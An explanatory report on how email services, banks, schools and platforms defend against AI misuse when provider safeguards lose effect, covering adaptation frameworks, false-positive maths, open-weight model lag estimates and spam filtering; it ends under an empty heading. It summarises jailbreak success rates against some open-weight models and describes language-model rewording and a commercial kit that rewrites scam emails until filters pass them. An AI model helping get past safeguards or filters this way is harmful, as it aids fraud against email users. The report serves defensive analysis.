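# How schools, banks, email services and platforms defend against AI misuse when providers' safeguards fail

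## Provider safeguards, downstream institutions and the steps from misuse to harm

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to deceive, cheat, harass or attack other people. Scammers write their messages with chatbots, students hand in essays that a model wrote, and teenagers use image generators to make fake nudes of girls at their school. The companies that build the models try to prevent this with provider safeguards, which are controls on their own models or products, such as refusals, filters, identity checks and account bans. Misuse that gets past these safeguards reaches downstream institutions, such as the email service that delivers the message, the bank that handles the payment or the school that marks the essay. These institutions have to deal with the results but have no control over the model.

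### What an AI company controls

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's controls in some detail. Anthropic sets a usage policy, trains its Claude models to decline certain requests, and tests them before release. When it tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so before the launch it added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. After a model's release, other models called classifiers scan the traffic for particular kinds of violation. If a classifier flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer entirely. It can also warn the user or close the account. Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations, so Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries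 for patterns.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. The share of bans that were mistaken can't be calculated from these figures, because most banned users never appealed. The total also includes bans for reasons other than misuse, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

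How much an AI provider can see depends on how it gives access to its model. In its own app, the provider runs everything, from the sign-up page to the check that compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. Many businesses instead connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface). These businesses build the product and deal with the end users. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* makes it optional for them to attach a scrambled ID to each end user's requests. Without an ID, Anthropic may see that a request breaks its rules but be unable to tell which of the business's users sent it.

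Most of these controls disappear with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output), and anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer cannot recall weights after release (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which puts off many casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. That person can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and run it on a private computer where the developer cannot see how it is used. Precautions the developer took before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, still have some effect.

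### What the company cannot see

Even a closed model's output leaves the company's service once someone copies it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an example, a romance scam run by people very likely in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and ran them on social media, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of invented tasks by bank transfer or digital wallet.

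OpenAI had the prompts but not the payment records, so it could not verify the figures the inputs suggested, which were hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. The banks could see money moving to a new recipient, but not the prompts behind the request. Providers can narrow this gap by passing on what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so the provider still decides what to share.

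A banned user can also turn to other tools. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. When harmful material is already public, someone other than the AI provider has to take it down. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a separate case in which the company closed the ChatGPT accounts behind a set of political posts, and the social network X appears to have suspended related accounts on its own initiative.

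A provider may be unable to identify misuse even when it can read every word. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing, in which a message imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. The text can be ordinary, such as a note about a project deadline that asks the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never received. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Homework raises the same problem, because a student who is cheating and a student who is revising can ask identical questions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that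 the main defences against misuse have to be downstream, in email scanning, browser protections, operating-system security and staff training.

They do make exceptions, such as for AI-generated child abuse material, which a model should refuse to make because it is harmful whatever the context. They also think that a provider reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has a much easier job than a model judging a single request. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts many of their points but objects to blanket rules about where to intervene. The romance scam partly supports both positions. OpenAI could learn a lot from the accounts, where a few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice, but by the time it banned them, the ads had run and, judging by the messages, victims had paid.

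### The five steps from a capability to its impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI model to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Separating these steps makes it easier to see who can act, and when. The paper illustrates them with spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation.

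A developer creates a model that writes fluent, persuasive text (development). The model becomes available to users, including a cybercriminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to generate tailored emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one of the emails, and the criminal gains access to sensitive files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

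Bernardi and colleagues call any measure that affects the development or diffusion of AI capabilities a capability-modifying intervention, a category that includes provider safeguards. A company might decide not to build a certain capability, train its model to refuse more requests, release it in stages, offer it only through an API or cut off customers who break the rules.

Everything later in the chain is adaptation, formally defined as reducing the expected harm while *holding fixed* which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy has the same split, between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Adaptation comes in three kinds, according to the step it is meant to prevent or soften.

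- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use less likely. The arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, which leaves the criminal with less to work from. Criminal penalties count as avoidance too. A court imposes them after the fact, but they do their work beforehand, by putting people off.
- **Defence** accepts that the emails will arrive and lowers the chance that they succeed. The company can train its staff, install a tool that warns about suspicious messages, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
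- **Remedy** starts after the break-in and limits what follows. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the company could have planted false documents on its servers. They also suggest that governments could make it less attractive for people with the relevant know-how to work for the foreign buyer, since stolen documents are often of little use without it.

In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter version for general readers, Bernardi replaces the rather dramatic example of an arms manufacturer with a financial scam by email, which is much closer to what banks and email services deal with every day. The defence is better spam filters, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for victims.

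Whether a measure counts as a defence or a remedy depends on which event is treated as the initial harm. For example, a scammer may persuade a bank customer to send money. If the initial harm is the money leaving the account, delaying the payment is a defence and refunding it is a remedy. If the initial harm is instead the customer starting to believe the scammer, the delay is a remedy too. Bernardi and colleagues recommend fixing one use, harm or impact first and working out the other steps from there. They present the scheme as a brainstorming aid and make no claims about the merits of the measures they list, so separate evidence is needed to show whether a given filter or refund rule works.

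### Where each institution acts

The table shows where the main downstream institutions sit on the chain from misuse to harm. In the table, the initial harm is the point at which the misuse succeeds against its target: the reader falls for the email, the essay earns its grade, the money leaves the account, the image goes online, or the attacker gets into the system.

| Institution | What reaches it | Where it can act |
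|---|---|---|
| Email services | Phishing and spam | Defence: filter messages before anyone reads them |
| Schools and universities | Work that a model wrote | Avoidance: set tasks where a model is little help. Defence: detect the work before it earns a grade |
| Banks | Cloned voices; payments by deceived customers | Defence: check identity, delay or stop payments. Remedy: refund victims |
| Platforms | Sexual deepfakes (AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent) | Defence: block known images at upload. Remedy: take them down |
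| App stores, hosts and payment companies | The businesses that sell deepfake tools | Avoidance: withdraw their services |
| Software maintainers | Attacks on flaws in their code | Defence: repair flaws before attackers use them |
| Regulators and courts | Complaints and cases from all these fields | Avoidance: punish offenders. Remedy: order compensation |

Regulators and courts can also oblige the other institutions to act. For example, they can require banks to refund scam victims instead of leaving the decision to each bank.

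Kapoor and Narayanan stress in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that spreading the defence over so many bodies avoids relying on a single chokepoint. Restricting access to models does rely on one, and a single technical advance that makes training cheaper could make that restriction ineffective. But spreading the defence requires many more people to act. They concede that this takes legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, at which they think the US government has a poor record, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences today. Who should carry the burden is also disputed.

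### The adaptation cycle and resilience

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work. The measurements feed into the next assessment of risk.

Information for the first step can come from reports of large training runs before a model exists, tests before its release, data on how people use it, and incident reports. Earlier information gives institutions more time to prepare. For example, the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. The second step involves comparing the costs of measures and checking how much legitimate activity each would hinder, using controlled trials if possible. Sometimes no suitable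 response exists yet and someone has to invent one, as engineers did with the airbag.

The third step often stalls. Government, business and the public may not share an understanding of what needs doing, institutions may lack the money or technical skill, and some problems need countries to coordinate. Measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. Road safety is a more encouraging precedent. Seatbelts, speed limits, awareness campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept rising. With AI, an institution has to complete the cycle within the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability without provider control.

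Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that it could become an empty buzzword in AI governance. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may mean replacing it. The definition matters in practice because a school could call itself resilient for doing either. A school that buys AI-detection software is trying to save the take-home essay, while one that moves to supervised exams has given up on it, at least for grading.

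Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Spam filters, essay detectors, voice checks and takedown systems all try to pick out a few cases of misuse from many innocent ones. A false positive is an innocent item or person that the check flags, and a false negative is a case of misuse that it misses. These defences are hard to measure partly because the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are misuse.

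Take an imaginary email filter that catches 90% of phishing messages and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate ones. It scans 100,000 messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is phishing. That makes 100 phishing messages. The filter catches 90 and misses 10, which are the false negatives. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate messages, or 999 false positives. Out of 1,089 flags, 90 are right, about 8%. Now send the same filter 100,000 messages of which 1 in 10 is phishing. It catches 9,000 and wrongly flags 900, so about 91% of its flags are right, although nothing about the filter has changed. As a formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of misuse that the check catches and *f* for the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags:

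share of flags that are right = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police in Wales used face-recognition software at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff to scan about 170,000 fans for people of interest. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of those flags (93%) were wrong. The errors came to less than 1.4% of the faces scanned, so a vendor could honestly advertise a low error rate even though most of the flags officers had to deal with were false.

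Institutions can make a positive result more likely to be correct by checking a narrower group in which the problem is more common. Doctors do this when they test patients who already have symptoms, and a bank can do it by questioning only payments that are unusual for the customer. Institutions can also make the check stricter or looser, but with the same technology, fewer false positives generally mean more false negatives. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Most fire alarms are false, and people put up with them because leaving a building for ten minutes is a minor inconvenience. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a similar nuisance. But a student falsely accused of cheating can lose a degree, so a detector accurate enough for sorting mail may be nowhere near accurate enough for identifying cheating.

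## How provider controls lose effect, and how quickly

The sooner provider safeguards lose their effect, the less time an institution has to build and tune its own checks. Safeguards can lose their effect in four ways: a harmful request may look legitimate, another provider may offer the same capability with fewer controls or none, the provider may choose weak controls to begin with, or users may circumvent strong ones.

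### Four ways past a safeguard

A request for an essay or a polite email gives a model no reason to refuse, so safeguards that rely on refusal have no effect on such requests from the day the model is released. Programming raises a similar problem with higher stakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that strong coding skills are highly valuable to legitimate customers but could also help someone attack a computer network. A developer that limits these skills may lose business.

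A user whom one provider turns away can try another, or download an open-weight model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer trace abuse to its source, send a fix to every copy, or make sure that the output carries a watermark or other label, which would help platforms spot fakes. Some of the paper's writers work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

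The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models don't have that barrier. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Some providers choose weak controls, as xAI did with image editing in its chatbot Grok. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. Safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and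 DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026).

Even where a provider applies strong controls, determined users sometimes find ways to make a model do what it should refuse.

Safeguards on closed models have improved, however. Bengio and colleagues looked at developers' reported results for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attacks succeeded less often on the newer models, although attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added stronger protections to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 in 2026 all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic ran this test on its own product. These improvements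 have no effect on people who have already switched to a different model.

### Why a fixed capability becomes cheap

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why restrictions on access tend to weaken over time. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it. But once one company has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it falls quickly as chips improve and developers find more efficient ways to train. So while controlling the frontier only requires monitoring the few largest projects, controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, requires monitoring more and more people.

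Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium to make. At first, governments could monitor large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI has followed a similar pattern. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an August 2025 estimate that models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

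Running a model of a given capability also gets cheaper over time. AISI compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

Toner concludes that trying to keep a capability out of reach indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive, and that governments should instead use the delay before it becomes widely available. Governments and companies can extend this delay, called the adaptation buffer, by holding back open release for a while, or start it earlier by forecasting the capability sooner. For example, OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast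 clear enough to say that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

Toner acknowledges that the time may not be enough. The necessary changes may be too hard to make, or a new technique may make models that are already public much better at hacking, which could end the buffer with hardly any warning.

### How far open-weight models lag on hacking

The best-measured part of the buffer is the lag between a closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability. To measure it for cybersecurity, AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as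 far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

The overall lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

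Closed models then improved sharply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders so they could fix software first. AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match this improvement. By late September, five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

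Epoch AI's figures put GLM-5.3 a little further back. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag with an index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, as Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. By then the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a five-point gap does not settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. A study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder describes, rated models by how long their tasks would take a human and put the lag at about 5.7 months.

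### How far they lag in general

For general ability, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the closed models that had led before it. The average lag was four months under a lenient rule that counted an open-weight model as level once the closed model's lead was no longer statistically significant. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required a higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general gap seems to have widened slightly while the cybersecurity gap AISI measured narrowed.

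*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, from 3 December 2026. It measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight model. The lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

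Other methods give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for the public tests. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), put that model about eight months behind, compared with five months on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks.

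All these comparisons use models that the public or outside testers can try. Companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so they could give institutions more notice by sharing their internal test results.

### Why these lags do not apply to voices or images

AISI states that its cybersecurity results are not evidence about other capabilities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by three to twelve months, depending on the capability. Even a single model can be close to the frontier in one field and well behind in another. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. The model's general lag of three months is therefore a poor guide to how soon hackers will have an equivalent of the best closed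 model.

Benchmarks of coding or mathematics do not measure voice cloning or image generation, which often rely on specialised models with different training data and different developers. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, but that test measures how well a model understands a picture, which is a different skill from making a convincing fake.

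How quickly provider controls lose effect also depends on how capable a tool the criminal needs. A hacker trying to break into well-defended software may need something close to the best model available. A teenager making a fake nude of a classmate needs only an image that other teenagers will believe, and a cloned voice has to be convincing for only one phone call. Once an uncontrolled tool is good enough for these uses, further progress at the frontier doesn't protect the victim. The wide use of open-weight image generators for child abuse material by November 2025 suggests that the buffer had already run out for sexual images. To clone a voice, a criminal can use a company that doesn't check for the speaker's consent.

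### Do controls last for one model generation?

Companies number their models in very different ways, so model generations are a poor measure of the buffer. These release dates come from Epoch AI and, for Gemini 4, from Mantell and Stewart.

| From one model to the next | Release dates | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 14 March 2023, 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 18 November 2025, 13 October 2026 | 11 |
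| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 24 November 2025, 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 5 February 2026, 16 April 2026 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 5 March 2026, 23 April 2026 | 1.6 |

Most of the measured lags fit within one generation if that means a new whole version number, but most do not if it means any new release. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5, and scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index (151.6 against 150.0). GPT-6 had not yet appeared, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, and GPT-5.5 followed three days later. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them, so the exact date on which open-weight models matched GPT-5 is debatable.

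Eight and a half months is also about twice Epoch's average lag, partly because Epoch counts from the last day the best closed models were still at the open-weight model's level. An institution preparing for what GPT-5 can do would start counting on the day GPT-5 came out, or earlier, so it may have somewhat longer than the average lag.

OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5 kept working after Kimi K2.6 came out, but they were no longer enough to keep that level of ability away from people OpenAI had banned. They had never done so for harmful requests that look ordinary. It is therefore also misleading to say that controls "fail" within a generation. Their loss of effect is better measured in months than in generations, and separately for each capability.

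### The exposed period

An institution is exposed when people can misuse a capability freely and it has no working defence yet. Let *B* be the adaptation buffer and *L* the adaptation lag, which is the time the institution takes to get a working defence in place. Both start on the day of the clear forecast. Then:

exposed period = max(0, *L* − *B*)

The "max" means that the exposed period is zero, and not negative, if the defence is ready early.

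Suppose a clear forecast of a capability appears on 1 January, and an open-weight model with that capability comes out on 1 May. The buffer is four months. A bank starts work at once and has a new check running the following 1 January, so its adaptation lag is twelve months. Its customers are exposed for 12 − 4 = 8 months. If the developer delays the open release by two months, the exposed period falls to six months. If the bank instead does the work in half the time, it falls to two. If the bank waits until May to start and still needs twelve months, its lag becomes sixteen months and its customers are exposed for twelve.

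*B* in this formula can be longer or shorter than the open-weight lag, because it starts when someone recognises the danger. If a company's internal tests reveal a capability three months before its model comes out, and an open-weight equivalent follows four months after the release, an institution that learns of the tests has seven months. If nobody recognises the danger until two months after the release, only two months remain. For essays and polite emails, the buffer ends when the closed model comes out, because its safeguards don't stop those requests. Unless someone gave a clear warning before then, the institution is exposed for the whole adaptation lag.

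The formula treats a defence as either working or not, whereas most defences improve gradually and attackers adjust to them. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI makes this point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. An institution that finishes its defence on time may therefore soon have to start again.

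People may also disagree about when a forecast became clear. Four other events are easier to date and allow comparisons between cases as different as student essays and bank fraud.

| Adaptation date | What counts |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | People can get the capability without effective provider control, whether from an open-weight model, a careless provider or an ordinary-looking request |
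| First large documented harm | A reliable source records serious losses or many victims |
| First institution-wide response | A whole bank, platform or school system changes its practice, as opposed to one teacher or one fraud team |
| Binding duty or standard in force | A law or compulsory standard takes effect, which may be long after its announcement |

The time from uncontrolled availability to the first institution-wide response is a rough minimum for the exposed period, because the first response may not work. A university that buys a detector is still exposed if the detector wrongly accuses students and misses most of the cheating. Harm may also have begun much earlier than the first documented case, since victims of scams and sexual deepfakes often stay silent. If documented harm comes before uncontrolled availability, people were probably misusing a closed product while its provider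 still had control.

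## Filtering spam and phishing email

Email services had been filtering spam for more than twenty years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then many of their checks did not depend on a message's wording, which is the part that AI changes most.

### One message through a mail service

On 1 June 2026, payroll departments across the United States received emails that seemed to come from their chief executive, asking them to pay the executive's salary into a new bank account. The same sender had just posed as sales executives to ask for lists of customers with unpaid bills. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), the two sets of emails reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The payroll email is hard for a mail service to catch because it passes most of the usual checks.

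The service first uses three standards to check where the message came from, since anyone can type any address into the "From" line. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving service looks for the sending server on that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving service verifies with a key published by the domain's owner. A message can pass both checks and still mislead the reader, because the domain that passes may differ from the one on the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one on the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask other services to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

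The payroll emails passed SPF and had a matching DKIM signature. The sender used a Slovak domain, correctly set up for Amazon's bulk email service, and entered the executive's name as the display name. The three standards can stop a criminal from using the company's own domain, but they don't cover the display name, which is a free-text field.

The service also checks the sender's reputation, which depends on how much mail the domain and server have sent before and how often people complained about it. Amazon's servers carry mail for many legitimate businesses, so blocking all of those servers would produce a huge number of false positives. A campaign that lasts less than three hours also ends before many complaints can arrive.

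Content scoring then estimates how closely the message resembles past spam, but a short, polite request to update bank details looks much like other payroll mail. The service also compares links with lists of known phishing pages and may open links and attachments in an isolated environment to see what they do. These checks matter a great deal against ordinary phishing, which mostly leads to fake sign-in pages. Criminals try to get around them by hiding the link in a QR code or by putting a "prove you are human" puzzle in front of the page to block automated scanners. The payroll email only asked for a reply, so it had no link or attachment to check.

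Finally, recipients can report the message as spam. Their reports damage the sender's reputation and give the filter new examples to learn from, but they come too late for anyone who has already answered.

| Check | What it examines | What AI-written text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Whether the domain's owner authorised the message | Nothing |
| Sender reputation | The past record of the domain and server | Nothing directly |
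| Content scoring | Words, phrases and layout | A lot, because the wording can look ordinary and differ in every copy |
| Links and attachments | Where a link leads and what a file does | Nothing, unless the text is persuasive enough to work without them |
| User reports | What recipients think of the message | Something, because there are fewer mistakes to notice |

### How a filter scores words

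Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". Spammers switched to "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounts, and the listed words also appeared in legitimate mail. Statistical filters instead learn from examples how strongly each word indicates spam. Mehran Sahami and colleagues described one of the first in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham popularized the idea in 2002.

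The standard method is called naive Bayes. For each word, the filter divides the share of spam that contains it by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. It then multiplies these ratios together, starting from the base rate *b*:

odds of spam = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

probability of spam = odds / (1 + odds)

The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another, which they aren't. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, with these invented counts:

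| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| click | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| selected | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| review | 90 | 100 | 0.9 |
| schedule | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a message is spam start at 1. The word "winner" multiplies them by 20 and "click" by 10, so a message with both has odds of 200, or a 99.5% probability of being spam. If a language model rewrites the same scam to say that the reader has been "selected" and should "review" the details and "schedule" a call, the odds fall to 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.27, or a probability of about 21%. "Selected" and "review" barely change the odds, and "schedule" lowers them because it is more common in legitimate mail.

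In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) trained a filter on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. In his mail, the word "sex" alone indicated a 97% probability of spam, "sexy" alone 99%, and the two together 99.97%. To avoid false positives, he counted every appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice and treated a message as spam only if its spam probability was above 90%. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had no false positives. But he tested it on his own mail, which was full of programming terms that spammers never used, and a filter shared by millions of people doesn't have that advantage.

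Graham also considered how spammers might respond. He thought they would have to make their messages indistinguishable from the reader's normal mail, and that such bland messages would attract few customers. They would also have to keep changing their servers, because his filter read the technical headers (the part of an email that records its route and sending software) along with the text. Language models have weakened the first obstacle, since they can write messages that sound both ordinary and persuasive, and can vary the wording for each recipient. But they don't provide spammers with servers that filters haven't already linked to spam.

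### What rewording does to a filter

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, measured how much email headers affect spam filtering. They took old spam that the open-source filter SpamAssassin had caught, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the text in a less aggressive style, and sent it through the filter again. The filter missed 107 of 1,135 messages (9.4%) when the original headers were kept, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date, and 101 of 137 (73.7%) when most of the headers were removed. Replacing suspicious words with milder ones got at most 0.4% of messages through. Rewriting with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about 0.17 cents per message.

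The 9.4% figure is closer than the 73.7% to what a spammer might gain against this filter from rewording alone. Without those headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam before any rewriting, so the 73.7% comes from only the few messages it could still catch. The spam was also almost twenty years old, and the filter ran on its default settings. GPT-3.5 refused between a fifth and a quarter of the requests and GPT-4o refused about 95%, but a spammer can avoid such refusals by using an open-weight model.

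*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that reworded phishing also caused problems for Gmail's filter and the commercial filter Proofpoint. Criminals can now buy software to do the rewording. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes a $6,000 kit that tests emails against spam filters and rewrites blocked ones until they get through.

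### How much malicious email AI writes

The best evidence on real attacks comes from Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the email security company Barracuda. They analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether a language model wrote a particular email, so the researchers calibrated their detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so any that a detector flags as AI-written are false positives. The researchers then ran the detectors on the newer emails.

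By April 2025, AI had written about 51% of spam and 14% of "business email compromise" messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague, boss or supplier to get money or information, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. Some were reworded versions of one another, which suggests that attackers were testing which version worked best. They were no more urgent in tone than messages written by people, so attackers seem to have been using AI to polish their emails rather than to change their tactics.

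The study included only emails that Barracuda had caught, so the results show that attackers use AI on a large scale, but not that AI helps them get past filters. If AI-written emails were better at evading detection, the true shares would be higher than 51% and 14%.

### Whether AI makes people click

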